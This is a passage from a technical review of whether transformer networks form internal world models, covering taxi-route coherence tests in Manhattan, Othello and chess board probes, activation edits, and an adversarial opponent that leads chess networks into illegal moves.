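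The researchers also kept some pairs of words from ever following each other. For example, if the animal square is next to the food square, the prompt might contain "dog" followed by "bread" and "cat" followed by "apple", but never "dog" followed by "apple". At the end of a long prompt, the model still gave higher scores to the withheld words than to words from squares that were not neighbours. The improvement over short prompts was 2.2 standard deviations for withheld pairs and 2.7 for ordinary ones.

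The count for a withheld pair of words is zero, so the model cannot have got this from counts of which word follows which. It could have used counts of which kind of word follows which, because the four words for each square were similar in meaning and the model had already learned in training to group them. A 4 by 4 grid has only 24 pairs of neighbouring squares, and a list of those pairs would be enough to pass the test. Predicting a single step does not require representing the squares as a grid, or how far apart two distant squares are.

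Hosseini and colleagues also found that the activations' path from one word to the next became straighter in the middle layers as the prompt grew longer, including for withheld pairs. They did not edit the activations, so it is unclear whether the straighter path helps the model predict the next word.

### Longer texts and larger models

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares models on long texts at four levels of difficulty. At the first level, a variable in a program gets a value once and keeps it. At the second, later lines can replace the value. At the third, the new value depends on the old one, as when pressing a switch turns a lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. The fourth covers any system with a fixed number of states, including shuffles of five objects. None of the pretrained models tested, including closed models from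 leading companies, reliably solved the third level.

A model that tracks the state can still fail on long texts, so such failure alone is not evidence of a shortcut. If the model makes a mistake in 1% of its updates, it will get through 100 updates without a mistake only about 37% of the time, and its accuracy will decline gradually as texts get longer. Li, Guo and Andreas found a steep drop just beyond the training length, which suggests that their networks had learned a method tied to that length. The lost pill is clearer evidence of a shortcut, because a single change produces the error and Tang and colleagues predicted it from the mechanism.

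Models can avoid part of the problem by writing out their reasoning. If a model writes down the contents of the boxes after every move, it only has to apply one change at a time to a state already in the text. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out each step also helps by shortening the stretch of text over which the model has to preserve information about whether an object has been removed. In CodeLlama, this information became harder to read at the box number as the list of changes grew.

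## Taxi rides in Manhattan: a test of whether the implied map is coherent

The possible states of a taxi ride are easier to list than the situations an ordinary story might describe, because each state is just the intersection the taxi has reached and its destination. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and tested whether their predictions were consistent with a single map. The networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map. Two years later, other researchers found an accurate map in the activations of one of these networks.

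### Corners and continuations

Vafa and colleagues describe the street map as a deterministic finite automaton, a system with finite sets of states and inputs and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and input. The states are the corners and the inputs are the turns. An illegal turn leads to a reject state with no way out, and a route is valid if it never reaches that state.

An invented town has two streets and four avenues, all two-way, which meet at eight corners:

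| | First Avenue | Second Avenue | Third Avenue | Fourth Avenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Street | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| South Street | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose a ride starts at corner 5. "East, north" goes through corner 6 to corner 2, and "north, east" goes through corner 1 to the same place. Any continuation that is valid after one route is therefore valid after the other.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, treats two histories as equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. The smallest automaton for a set of valid sequences has one state for each group of equivalent histories. The coherence test described with the lamp texts relies on this result when it compares the continuations that a network predicts.

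Comparing only the next turn can miss errors in the implied map. A taxi can go north, east or west from both corner 6 and corner 7, so a network that confused the two would still predict legal next turns at both. The difference appears one turn later, because "east, east" leads from corner 6 to corner 8 but runs off the edge of town from corner 7. The same problem arises in Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, sorted 4,516 intersections by their legal turns and found only 104 different sets, an average of about 43 intersections per set.

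Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Any column with space left is a legal move. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet if the columns hold 1,000 discs each, its prediction is legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the automaton if its next-token predictions are exactly right after every valid history, but this example shows that a model can be nearly right about the next token without having recovered anything.

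### Compression and distinction

A trained network gives every token a nonzero probability, so the test needs a threshold below which a token counts as rejected. Vafa and colleagues set this threshold, $\epsilon$, at 0.01. The network accepts a continuation after a history if it gives each token of the continuation, in turn, a probability above 0.01.

The compression score uses pairs of different histories that lead to the same state. The experimenters sample 30 complete continuations that the network accepts after one history and check whether it also accepts them after the other. A pair fails if the network rejects even one token, and the score is the average share of pairs that pass.

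The distinction scores use pairs of histories that lead to different states, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $D$ be the set of continuations that are valid from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. The boundary $B$ contains those members of $D$ that become invalid from $q_2$ only at their last token. Let $\hat{D}$ and $\hat{B}$ be the corresponding sets for the network, with "accepted" in place of "valid". Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{D}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap D|}{|\hat{B}|}$$

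Recall is the share of true differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are true.

For corners 6 and 7, with continuations of up to three turns, the boundary has three members: "east, east", "north, east, east" and "east, north, east". If a network accepts "east, east" only after a ride to corner 6, but accepts the other two after rides to both corners, its recall is 1/3. If it also rejects "west, north" after the ride to corner 7, although that route is legal from both corners, its own boundary has two members, one of them false, so its precision is 1/2.

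Neither kind of score is enough alone. The Connect-4 model with fixed probabilities treats all histories alike, so it gets a perfect compression score and a recall of zero.

### Three kinds of route

The New York taxi records contain only each ride's start and end points, so Vafa and colleagues generated the routes themselves, using three methods.

| Training data | How a route is made | Routes | Tokens |
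|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | the shortest path from pickup to drop-off | 2.9 million | 0.12 billion |
| Noisy routes | the shortest path after simulated traffic has lengthened the streets at random | 31 million | 1.7 billion |
| Random walks | 3 to 100 random legal turns from a random start | 91 million | 4.7 billion |

Each training text gives the origin, the destination, a compass direction for every turn and a marker for the end of the ride. The map has 4,580 intersections, and each state pairs the current intersection with the destination, giving about 21 million states. The network trained on the shortest routes has 12 layers and 89 million parameters. The other two networks each have 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

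The networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of origin and destination. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. The table compares results from the earlier kinds of test with the new scores.

| Network | Legal next turn | Linear probe for the current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
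| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy routes | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. The network trained on random walks distinguishes states almost without error, but it fails half of the compression tests. Its compression score is 100% when the continuations are only one turn long, so the inconsistencies appear only in longer continuations.

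### Streets that do not exist

To make the inconsistencies visible, Vafa and colleagues had each network generate 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections, then tried to draw a map on which those routes would be possible. A program kept the intersections in their real places and used real streets wherever a route followed them. When a route made an illegal turn, the program added a street to a nearby intersection, chosen to make as many of the following turns legal as possible. The map for the random-walk network has streets that face the wrong way, such as one labelled northwest that heads east, and others that would need flyovers to cross other streets.

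A correct map combined with occasional slips might also produce a strange drawing, so Vafa and colleagues ran a control. They took valid routes and changed the direction of one turn in some of them, so that the share of invalid routes matched the network's. The drawing from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

The control covers only one kind of error. After a change of this kind, the remaining turns still fit the streets the taxi really took, so the program can usually connect two corners that are neighbours in reality. A network might instead lose track of where the taxi is and produce the next several turns as if from a different intersection. The program would then have to draw a street between two places that are not neighbours. Beckmann and colleagues point out more generally that one cannot tell from the drawing whether the network has a bad map or has misplaced the taxi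 on a good one.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks on rides with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that still left time to reach the destination. A random detour is any such turn, and an adversarial detour is the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage of valid rides for different detour probabilities.

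| Network | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy routes | random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest routes | adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy routes | adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The 1% column is the most informative because it shows that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly three rides in ten, and about three in ten failed.

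This is strong evidence against a coherent map in the first two networks. After a detour, the taxi is at an ordinary corner with an ordinary destination, and the network would very probably have found a valid route if the ride had started there. It fails because the ride so far includes an unusual turn, even though earlier turns no longer matter once the taxi's position is known.

### Othello and seating puzzles

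Vafa and colleagues applied the same scores to the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues, one trained on random games and the other on championship games.

| Othello network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The high compression score is consistent with the probes and edits that found a representation of the board in the network trained on random games, but it is weaker evidence about positions late in the game. To find pairs of histories, the experimenters simulated 1,000 random games and used boards that at least two games reached. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from the opening.

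They also tested eight large language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on puzzles about three people in three seats. Here the state is the set of seating arrangements that remain possible. For example, "A is sitting in seat 2" leaves two arrangements, BAC and CAB. "B is two seats away from C" leaves the same two, so any further statement that is consistent with one of these statements should also be consistent with the other.

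When the statements determined the whole arrangement, the models answered correctly 77% to 100% of the time, and GPT-4 was always right. Their compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 (GPT-4 scored 0.21), and their distinction recall never exceeded 0.57.

These low scores are weaker evidence of incoherence than they appear. The experimenters could not see the models' probabilities, so they asked for verdicts on up to five further statements after each text in a pair, and the pair failed if the verdicts differed on any statement. Suppose a model tracks the state correctly but gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, at random. Its two verdicts on a given statement will agree 82% of the time, but its verdicts on all five statements will agree only 37% of the time. A compression score of 0.37 could therefore come from a model that tracks the state correctly but reasons unreliably.

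### Why random data gives more coherent networks

In both Manhattan and Othello, the networks trained on random sequences were far more coherent than those trained on sensible ones. In Manhattan, the amount of data could explain the gap between random walks and shortest routes, since there were almost 40 times as many tokens of random walks, but it can't explain the gap between random walks and noisy routes. Beckmann and colleagues calculate that the network trained on noisy routes processed about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the network trained on random walks, which has the same architecture.

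The variety of the random walks is a better explanation. A random walk can leave an intersection by any street, so the training data includes turns that no efficient driver would make, and the network learns where they lead. Many different routes also reach the same intersection and continue from it in every possible way. A network trained on shortest routes never has to recover from a wrong turn during training. Knowing the rules also helps more directly with predicting random data, as it did in Othello.

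This last point is also a problem for the scores. A network that had a flawless map and predicted shortest routes perfectly would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way. The test would count those turns as rejected, so the network's distinction recall would be low even though it had the whole map. The same applies to the championship network in Othello, since good players avoid many legal moves. Low recall after training on expert data therefore shows that a network does not accept everything the rules allow, but not that it has no model of the rules. The failures after detours don't have this weakness, because any valid route would pass that test.

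### The choice of threshold

The scores also depend heavily on $\epsilon$. The next table gives the random-walk network's scores at four thresholds, from a smaller set of tests.

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a high threshold, small differences in probability can push a legal turn below the cutoff after one history but not after the other, which lowers the compression score. With a very low threshold, the network accepts illegal turns, so different states look alike and recall falls sharply. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold, and no threshold does give a perfect result. But at 0.0001 all three scores are at least 0.79, so the network looks much less incoherent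 than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. For the network trained on shortest routes, precision and recall stay below 0.4 at all four thresholds, so changing the threshold does little to help it.

They also tried other ways of deciding what a network accepts. With one rule, which accepts the most probable tokens until their total probability exceeds 99.9%, the random-walk network scored 0.73 for compression and 1.00 on both distinction measures.

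The compression score is very strict because all 30 continuations must pass. If each continuation has 60 turns, testing one pair of histories involves 1,800 probabilities. If failures were independent, a network would fail half of its pairs when only about one turn in 2,600 fell below the threshold. A network could therefore score 0.50 even if it almost always treats the two histories alike.

A network can also score high on compression by producing the same wrong continuations for both histories. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on random walks and measured it throughout training. After 200 updates, its compression score was 0.40, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets.

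### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues analysed the networks that Vafa and colleagues had released, and closely reproduced their compression scores. To look for the map in the activations, they averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection, which gave one vector per intersection. They then estimated the taxi's position on new rides by finding the vector closest to the current activation. In the best layer of the random-walk network, this was right 99.7% of the time.

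To test whether the network uses these vectors, the researchers edited the taxi's position in the network's activations. They chose two intersections that were each one turn from the same destination, but in different directions. When the taxi reached one of them, they subtracted its vector from the activation and added the vector of the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the network predicted the turn that leads to the destination from the second intersection. It never predicted that turn without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases with vectors for random intersections.

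A map needs connections between places, so they also tested for streets. They trained one linear probe for each of the eight directions to predict, from the current activation, which intersection a turn would lead to. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal turns at intersections left out of their training. In a separate test, they added the vector for an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection vectors grew the most. It was the correct neighbour's vector 76.6% of the time. These results are evidence of a rule for updating the state, which the studies of cities and dates could not provide.

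The network also seems to work out the taxi's current position from recent positions instead of from the full list of turns. When the researchers removed the information about past positions from rides of about 30 turns, they could identify the current position only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Restoring the information about the last six positions raised this to 91.7%.

A separate part of the activation encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the network reached 23% of distant destinations instead of 94%, but more than 99% of its turns were still legal. Making legal turns and heading toward the destination therefore depend on different parts of the network.

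### How a network with a map makes illegal turns

The vectors for the 4,516 intersections overlap, because 90% of the variation between them lies in 244 dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. If the signal for the true position is weak, random variation in the activation can make another intersection's vector more active than the correct one, and the network may then predict a turn that is legal there but not at the true position.

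Many such slips do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, so a network that confuses them often still makes a legal turn, and it can use its record of recent positions to recover. In a later study that also examines planetary orbits, Vafa and others treat this kind of grouping as a flaw. Beckmann and colleagues argue that it can coexist with a real map and even protect against errors.

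The harmful slips are concentrated in situations that training rarely includes. In a typical training ride, the destination is 9 turns from the start, but in the rides used to draw the strange map it is 32. Beckmann and colleagues looked at moments when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. These moments make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test rides, but they account for 57% of the illegal turns. Detours have a similar effect because a long series of forced turns leaves the taxi far from its destination late in the ride.

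The failures in the compression test also arise late in the ride. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations identified the correct intersection at the end of both histories. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 for destinations within 4 turns to 0.17 for those more than 60 turns away. The score therefore depends on how well the network handles the rest of the ride, even when its activations correctly identify where both histories end.

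As a final check, they added the vector for the correct intersection to the activation after every turn. The share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation that the model loses track of its position, but 31% of the pairs still failed the compression test, so that may not be the only problem.

### Which networks lack a map

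The same measurements gave very different results for the other two networks.

| Measurement | Shortest routes | Noisy routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position worked in most cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Turns for which a probe found the next intersection | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
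| Rides between random pairs that stayed on real streets | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

These results differ from those of Vafa and colleagues mainly because of the method. Their trained probe found the current intersection 91% of the time in the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a probe, which was correct 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaged vectors. But edits with the probe's directions redirected the next turn in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for edits with the averaged vectors. A probe can therefore read the position from this network, but the network's choice of turn seldom depends on what the probe reads.

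An illegal turn alone does not show that a network lacks a map. The random-walk network can misplace the taxi in rarely visited situations, but its record of the streets is largely correct. In the other two networks, single detours cause failures in ordinary situations, the streets are hard to find in the activations, and edits to the position mostly fail. These results make it unlikely that either network has a usable map of the whole city, although both encode the direction of the destination. They might still have a map in a form that these methods miss.

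### Attempts to make the map more coherent

Later work has tried to improve coherence by changing the training task. An ordinary transformer has access to every earlier token, so it can predict the next one without summarising the ride so far in one activation. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a small second network to predict the transformer's next activation from its current activation and the next token. They prove that if the next-token and next-activation predictions are both perfect, the transformer's activation contains everything in the history that helps predict future tokens.

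The networks trained on the random walks went through the data six times instead of once, because performance had not levelled off after the first pass. The table compares the results, and its last column gives the share of valid rides when random detours replace 75% of the network's choices.

| Training task | Valid rides | Compression | Valid rides with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
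| Several tokens ahead | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next activation | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Even with ordinary next-token training, these scores are higher than the original 0.50 for compression and 74% for detours, which suggests that the first random-walk network had not finished learning. However, Beckmann and colleagues measured lower compression scores for the released networks, 0.52 with next-token training alone and 0.56 with the added task. By their measurements, longer training did not improve compression and the new task helped only slightly, but they confirmed that both networks handle detours better than the original.

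*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* applied a related method to the harder case of shortest routes. Training a network to predict several tokens ahead makes its activations more similar for histories with the same future, which should help compression but can also create false links. For example, when the researchers trained a very simple model to predict two steps ahead on only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, it also strengthened the link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. To discourage false links, they added a penalty that keeps each prediction for a later step close to the activation the network computes after reading the steps in between.

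With this penalty and predictions up to eight tokens ahead, the average similarity between activations for different histories that end in the same state rose from 0.69 to 0.85. The network's behaviour changed much less. Compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14, distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29, and the share of valid rides with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%. Ordinary next-token training on random walks had already reached a compression score of 0.50, so the choice of routes mattered far more than the change to the training task.

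## Chess: near-perfect legality and the games that break it

Researchers can train networks on far more human games in chess than in Othello, because websites offer billions of recorded chess games. The Othello network trained on championship games may have done poorly because it had too few of them. Networks trained on millions of chess games play legal moves more than 99% of the time, but in 2026 two researchers built an opponent that leads such networks into illegal moves.

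The list of moves again determines the state, but the rules are more complicated than Othello's. Each type of piece moves differently, most pieces cannot jump over others, and no move may leave the player's own king under attack.

### Asking a network where the pieces are

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) reported the first careful test in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 games. Their notation gives each move's starting and ending squares, with one token per square, so "f1b5" means that the piece on f1 moves to b5.

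With this notation, an experimenter can test the network without a probe. After the moves "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6", the experimenter adds "f1" and checks which square the network predicts next. The white bishop on f1 can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1, it may not be representing the piece as a bishop. If it predicts g2, it may not be tracking the white pawn there.

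Toshniwal and colleagues ran this test 51 to 100 moves into games, using move lists that were not in the training data. After training on 200,000 games, the network predicted a legal square 97.7% of the time when the prompt named the piece that the player moved next, and 91.9% of the time when it named another piece that could move. With 15,000 training games, the figures were 74.0% and 65.5%. The gap between the prompts suggests that the network relied partly on what players tend to do, since the rules apply equally to both pieces.

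They also trained a version in which 15% of the moves included a letter for the type of piece. They could then end a prompt with "N", for knight, and check which square the network predicted. The square held a movable piece of the right type in 100.0% of cases when the letter matched the piece moved next in the game, and in 99.6% when it was for another type. However, the letters gave this network some information about the state during training that a plain list of moves does not provide.

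### A board and a skill rating in the activations

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from Lichess. The networks read the games one character at a time in ordinary chess notation. The smaller network played legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. In a sample of 100 games that a network played, every game differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the network was not copying whole games.

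Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece, using the "mine" and "yours" labels that had worked in Othello. He also tested whether a linear probe could tell players with Elo ratings below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050. Chess sites calculate these ratings from each player's past results. The table shows the best accuracy across layers.

| Network | Squares | Skill group |
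|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

The training texts contained no ratings, but strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating a player's skill helps predict the next move. This is a small example of what Sutskever's argument about compression implies, since skill is a hidden cause of the text.

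To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the activations. He sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on the original board and on the edited board without the piece.

| Network | Edit | Legal on original board | Legal on edited board |
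|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | none | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | piece removed | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | none | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | piece removed | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The edit did more than discourage the network from moving the chosen piece; it also changed how the network treated the rest of the board. In the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the edited board and only 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% were legal on the edited board alone. Those moves must go to or through the emptied square, and without the edit, at most 0.1% of the network's moves could have been of this kind. Still, about 8% of the moves were illegal on the edited board, and Karvonen found that removing one pawn also made the encoding of other pawns less distinct.

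He edited skill by adding a vector equal to the average activation in 2,000 games between strong players minus the average in 2,000 games between weak ones. From the normal starting position, the larger network's score against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%, counting a draw as half a win. Subtracting the vector lowered the score to 11.9%, but many kinds of damage to a network would make it play worse.

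The more convincing result came from games that began with 20 random moves, where the network scored only 16.7%. Adding the vector raised this to 43.2%. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of these games as being between weak players, so the network had apparently been predicting a weak player's moves even though it could play better.

### Soundness, and an opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, asked whether networks like these ever break the rules. They call a network sound if its chosen continuation is valid after every valid sequence. Write $W(s)$ for the set of legal moves after the game $s$, and $m(s)$ for the move that the network chooses. The network is sound if

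$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal game $s$ that is not yet over. This avoids two difficulties with the Manhattan scores, because it needs no probability threshold and does not penalise a network for avoiding legal but bad moves. On the other hand, a single mistake in any possible game makes a network unsound, so the informative question is how easily somebody can find one.

Test games seldom contain the positions that cause mistakes, so Balogh and Jelasity wrote a program to search for them. The adversary plays White and always moves legally. Before each move, it tries out all its legal moves and runs the network on each resulting game. It then plays

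$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

where $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability that the network gives to reply $b$ after move $a$. In words, it picks the move after which some illegal reply looks most attractive to the network.

Suppose the adversary, playing White, has three legal moves. The network's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 0.01 after the first, 0.04 after the second and 0.20 after the third, so the adversary plays the third. If no legal reply has a probability above 0.15, the network plays the illegal move and the attack succeeds. If a legal reply has a probability of 0.60, the network plays it, and the adversary searches again on its next turn.

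They trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish against other engines, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen had used. One objective is ordinary next-token prediction. Another trains the network to give equal probability to every legal choice, which teaches the rules more directly. The other two are these same objectives with a board probe trained together with the network.

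The networks trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on games kept out of training. The table shows how often different opponents made four of the next-token networks fail. A network fails if it makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. Each figure comes from 1,000 games that began with ten moves from a training game, five by each player.

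| Training games | Legal moves in test games | Opponent plays the network's favourite legal move | Opponent plays random moves | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 41.9% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 40.8% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 17.2% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 99.9% | 28.7% | 10.7% | about 39% |

One opponent always plays the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, as in the adversarial detours in Manhattan. It succeeded in only 51.6% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, so playing unlikely moves is much less effective than looking for the network's mistakes.

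Illegal moves account for 44.5 percentage points of the 97.2% figure, and wrongly predicted endings for 50.2. A wrong ending also breaks the rules, but it shows less about whether the network knows how the pieces move. Still, the network made illegal moves in far more games than expected from its legal-move rate. The attacked games lasted about 51 moves after the opening, and the network made about half of those moves. If its mistakes were spread evenly over positions, it would make an illegal move in about 4% of such games.

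Game length complicates the comparison between opponents. The training games have at most 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that length. They take this as a sign that these networks do not use an abstract representation of the board. But the failures may have nothing to do with chess, because the GPT-2 architecture learns a separate vector for each position in a text, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest game. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 networks with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes positions differently, and most of those networks' errors came before move 150. The adversary succeeded in 97.9% of games against the LLaMA network trained on 10 million random games, so untrained position vectors cannot explain the main result.

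### Why the human-game network looks better

In Othello and Manhattan, random training data gave more coherent networks than sensible moves did. In chess, the network trained on human games seems sounder, but part of the difference comes from how the test works. In a position with 25 legal moves, a perfect predictor of random play gives each about 4%, so an illegal move needs only slightly more than that to become the top prediction. A network trained on human games may give half its probability to one good move, so an illegal move needs a much higher probability to rank first.

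A strong player can also win before it has time to make a mistake. Against random moves, the human-game network's games lasted only about 50 moves after the opening, presumably because it often won quickly. A second network, trained on the same games to treat all legal moves as equally likely, played for about 132 moves. It failed in 91.4% of games, compared with 10.7% for the human-game network, even though its legal-move rate on test games was slightly higher, at 99.98%.

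Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network trained on human games was keeping to familiar positions, so they replaced the openings from its training data with random legal ones.

| Opponent | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Network's favourite legal moves | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

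The adversary's success more than doubled, and even random play made the network fail in half the games that began with 60 random moves. Some of the increase may come from testing later in the game, since the familiar openings had only ten moves. Karvonen's result on skill suggests that random openings may also make the network predict weak players. Such players are less predictable, so the network would spread its probabilities more evenly, and an illegal move could rank first with a lower probability. But the training data contained no illegal moves by players of any strength, so a low estimate of skill cannot explain the mistakes by itself. The network must also have learned the rules less reliably for positions that people seldom reach.

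### Whether the network uses the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board state decoded by a probe has little influence on the predicted moves. Their linear probes, trained on activations after the last layer, classified 95.5% of squares correctly in the next-token network trained on 10 million random games and 97.0% in the one trained on human games. On squares that held a piece or that the probe classified as occupied, accuracy was 88.1% and 91.8%, respectively.

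If the network chose its moves from this board, an opponent whose moves make the probe misread the board should also make the network err. An opponent built to test this chooses the legal move that maximises the probe's error. It increased the probe's errors but caused few illegal replies. Against the human-game network, it caused an illegal move in about 6% of games, fewer than the opponent that played the moves the network rated most likely.

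They next compared gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to an activation is the direction in which a small change would increase that loss fastest. If $g_B$ is the gradient of the board probe's loss and $g_N$ that of the next-token loss, their cosine distance is

$$1 - \frac{g_B \cdot g_N}{\|g_B\|\,\|g_N\|}$$

A distance of 0 means the directions are the same, and 1 means they are perpendicular. The averages for the 24 networks ranged from 0.966 to 1.000. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activation.

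This is weak evidence, because most pairs of directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Also, the gradient of the probe's loss comes almost entirely from squares that the probe classifies with low confidence, even if the choice of move depends on other squares.

They also compared moves and boards more directly, by collecting the illegal moves that the network made against the probe-confusing opponent and checking whether each would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe. Most were illegal on that board too. Only 14.4% of the illegal moves by the network trained on 10 million random games would have been legal, and 19.3% of those by the human-game network.

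A network could also make such a mistake if it represents the board correctly but applies an incomplete set of rules. For example, it might fail to account for the fact that moving a knight exposes its king. Balogh and Jelasity's classification of errors makes this plausible, because the most common errors include attempts to move a piece that cannot move and a varied group that includes jumping over pieces and castling illegally. The only errors they clearly attribute to a wrong board are attempts to move from an empty square or to move an opponent's piece.

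### Which layer the experimenters examined

The choice of layer explains much of the apparent conflict with Karvonen's edits. After the last layer, the network only converts the activation into probabilities. No layer remains to compute legal moves from a board stored in that activation, and no later position in the text uses it. A network that used the board in its middle layers could still carry a readable copy to the end, where it would have no effect.

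Karvonen made his most successful edits across several layers. In the 16-layer network, these were five layers in the middle and later part, not including the last. He also tried editing one layer at a time in the 8-layer network:

| Edited layer | Legal on edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Without any edit, 41.0% of the moves were legal on the edited board. Editing the fifth layer raised this to 85.5%, but editing the last layer changed almost nothing. Karvonen's network, too, therefore had a board in its last layer that did not drive its predictions, although it used the board in earlier layers. The 2026 results would be expected from such a network, so they do not show that the middle layers of the newer networks lack a usable board. Balogh and Jelasity did not report editing those layers,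 which would test this directly.

Adding a jointly trained probe to next-token training made the board decoded from their networks almost perfect for the large datasets, but the adversary still succeeded in 97.6% of games when the training data was 10 million random games, and in about 35% when it was human games. Training a network to report the right board is evidently not enough to make it play legally. The probe again sits after the last layer, so the network may finish computing parts of the board too late to use them. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks to output the complete state after every move, so it compares how well architectures can learn to track a game, not what next-token prediction leads them to learn.

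### General-purpose language models

Chatbots are trained on text about many subjects, including chess, and experimenters usually give them the current board as text. When they do, the chatbots' mistakes involve the rules more than tracking the pieces.

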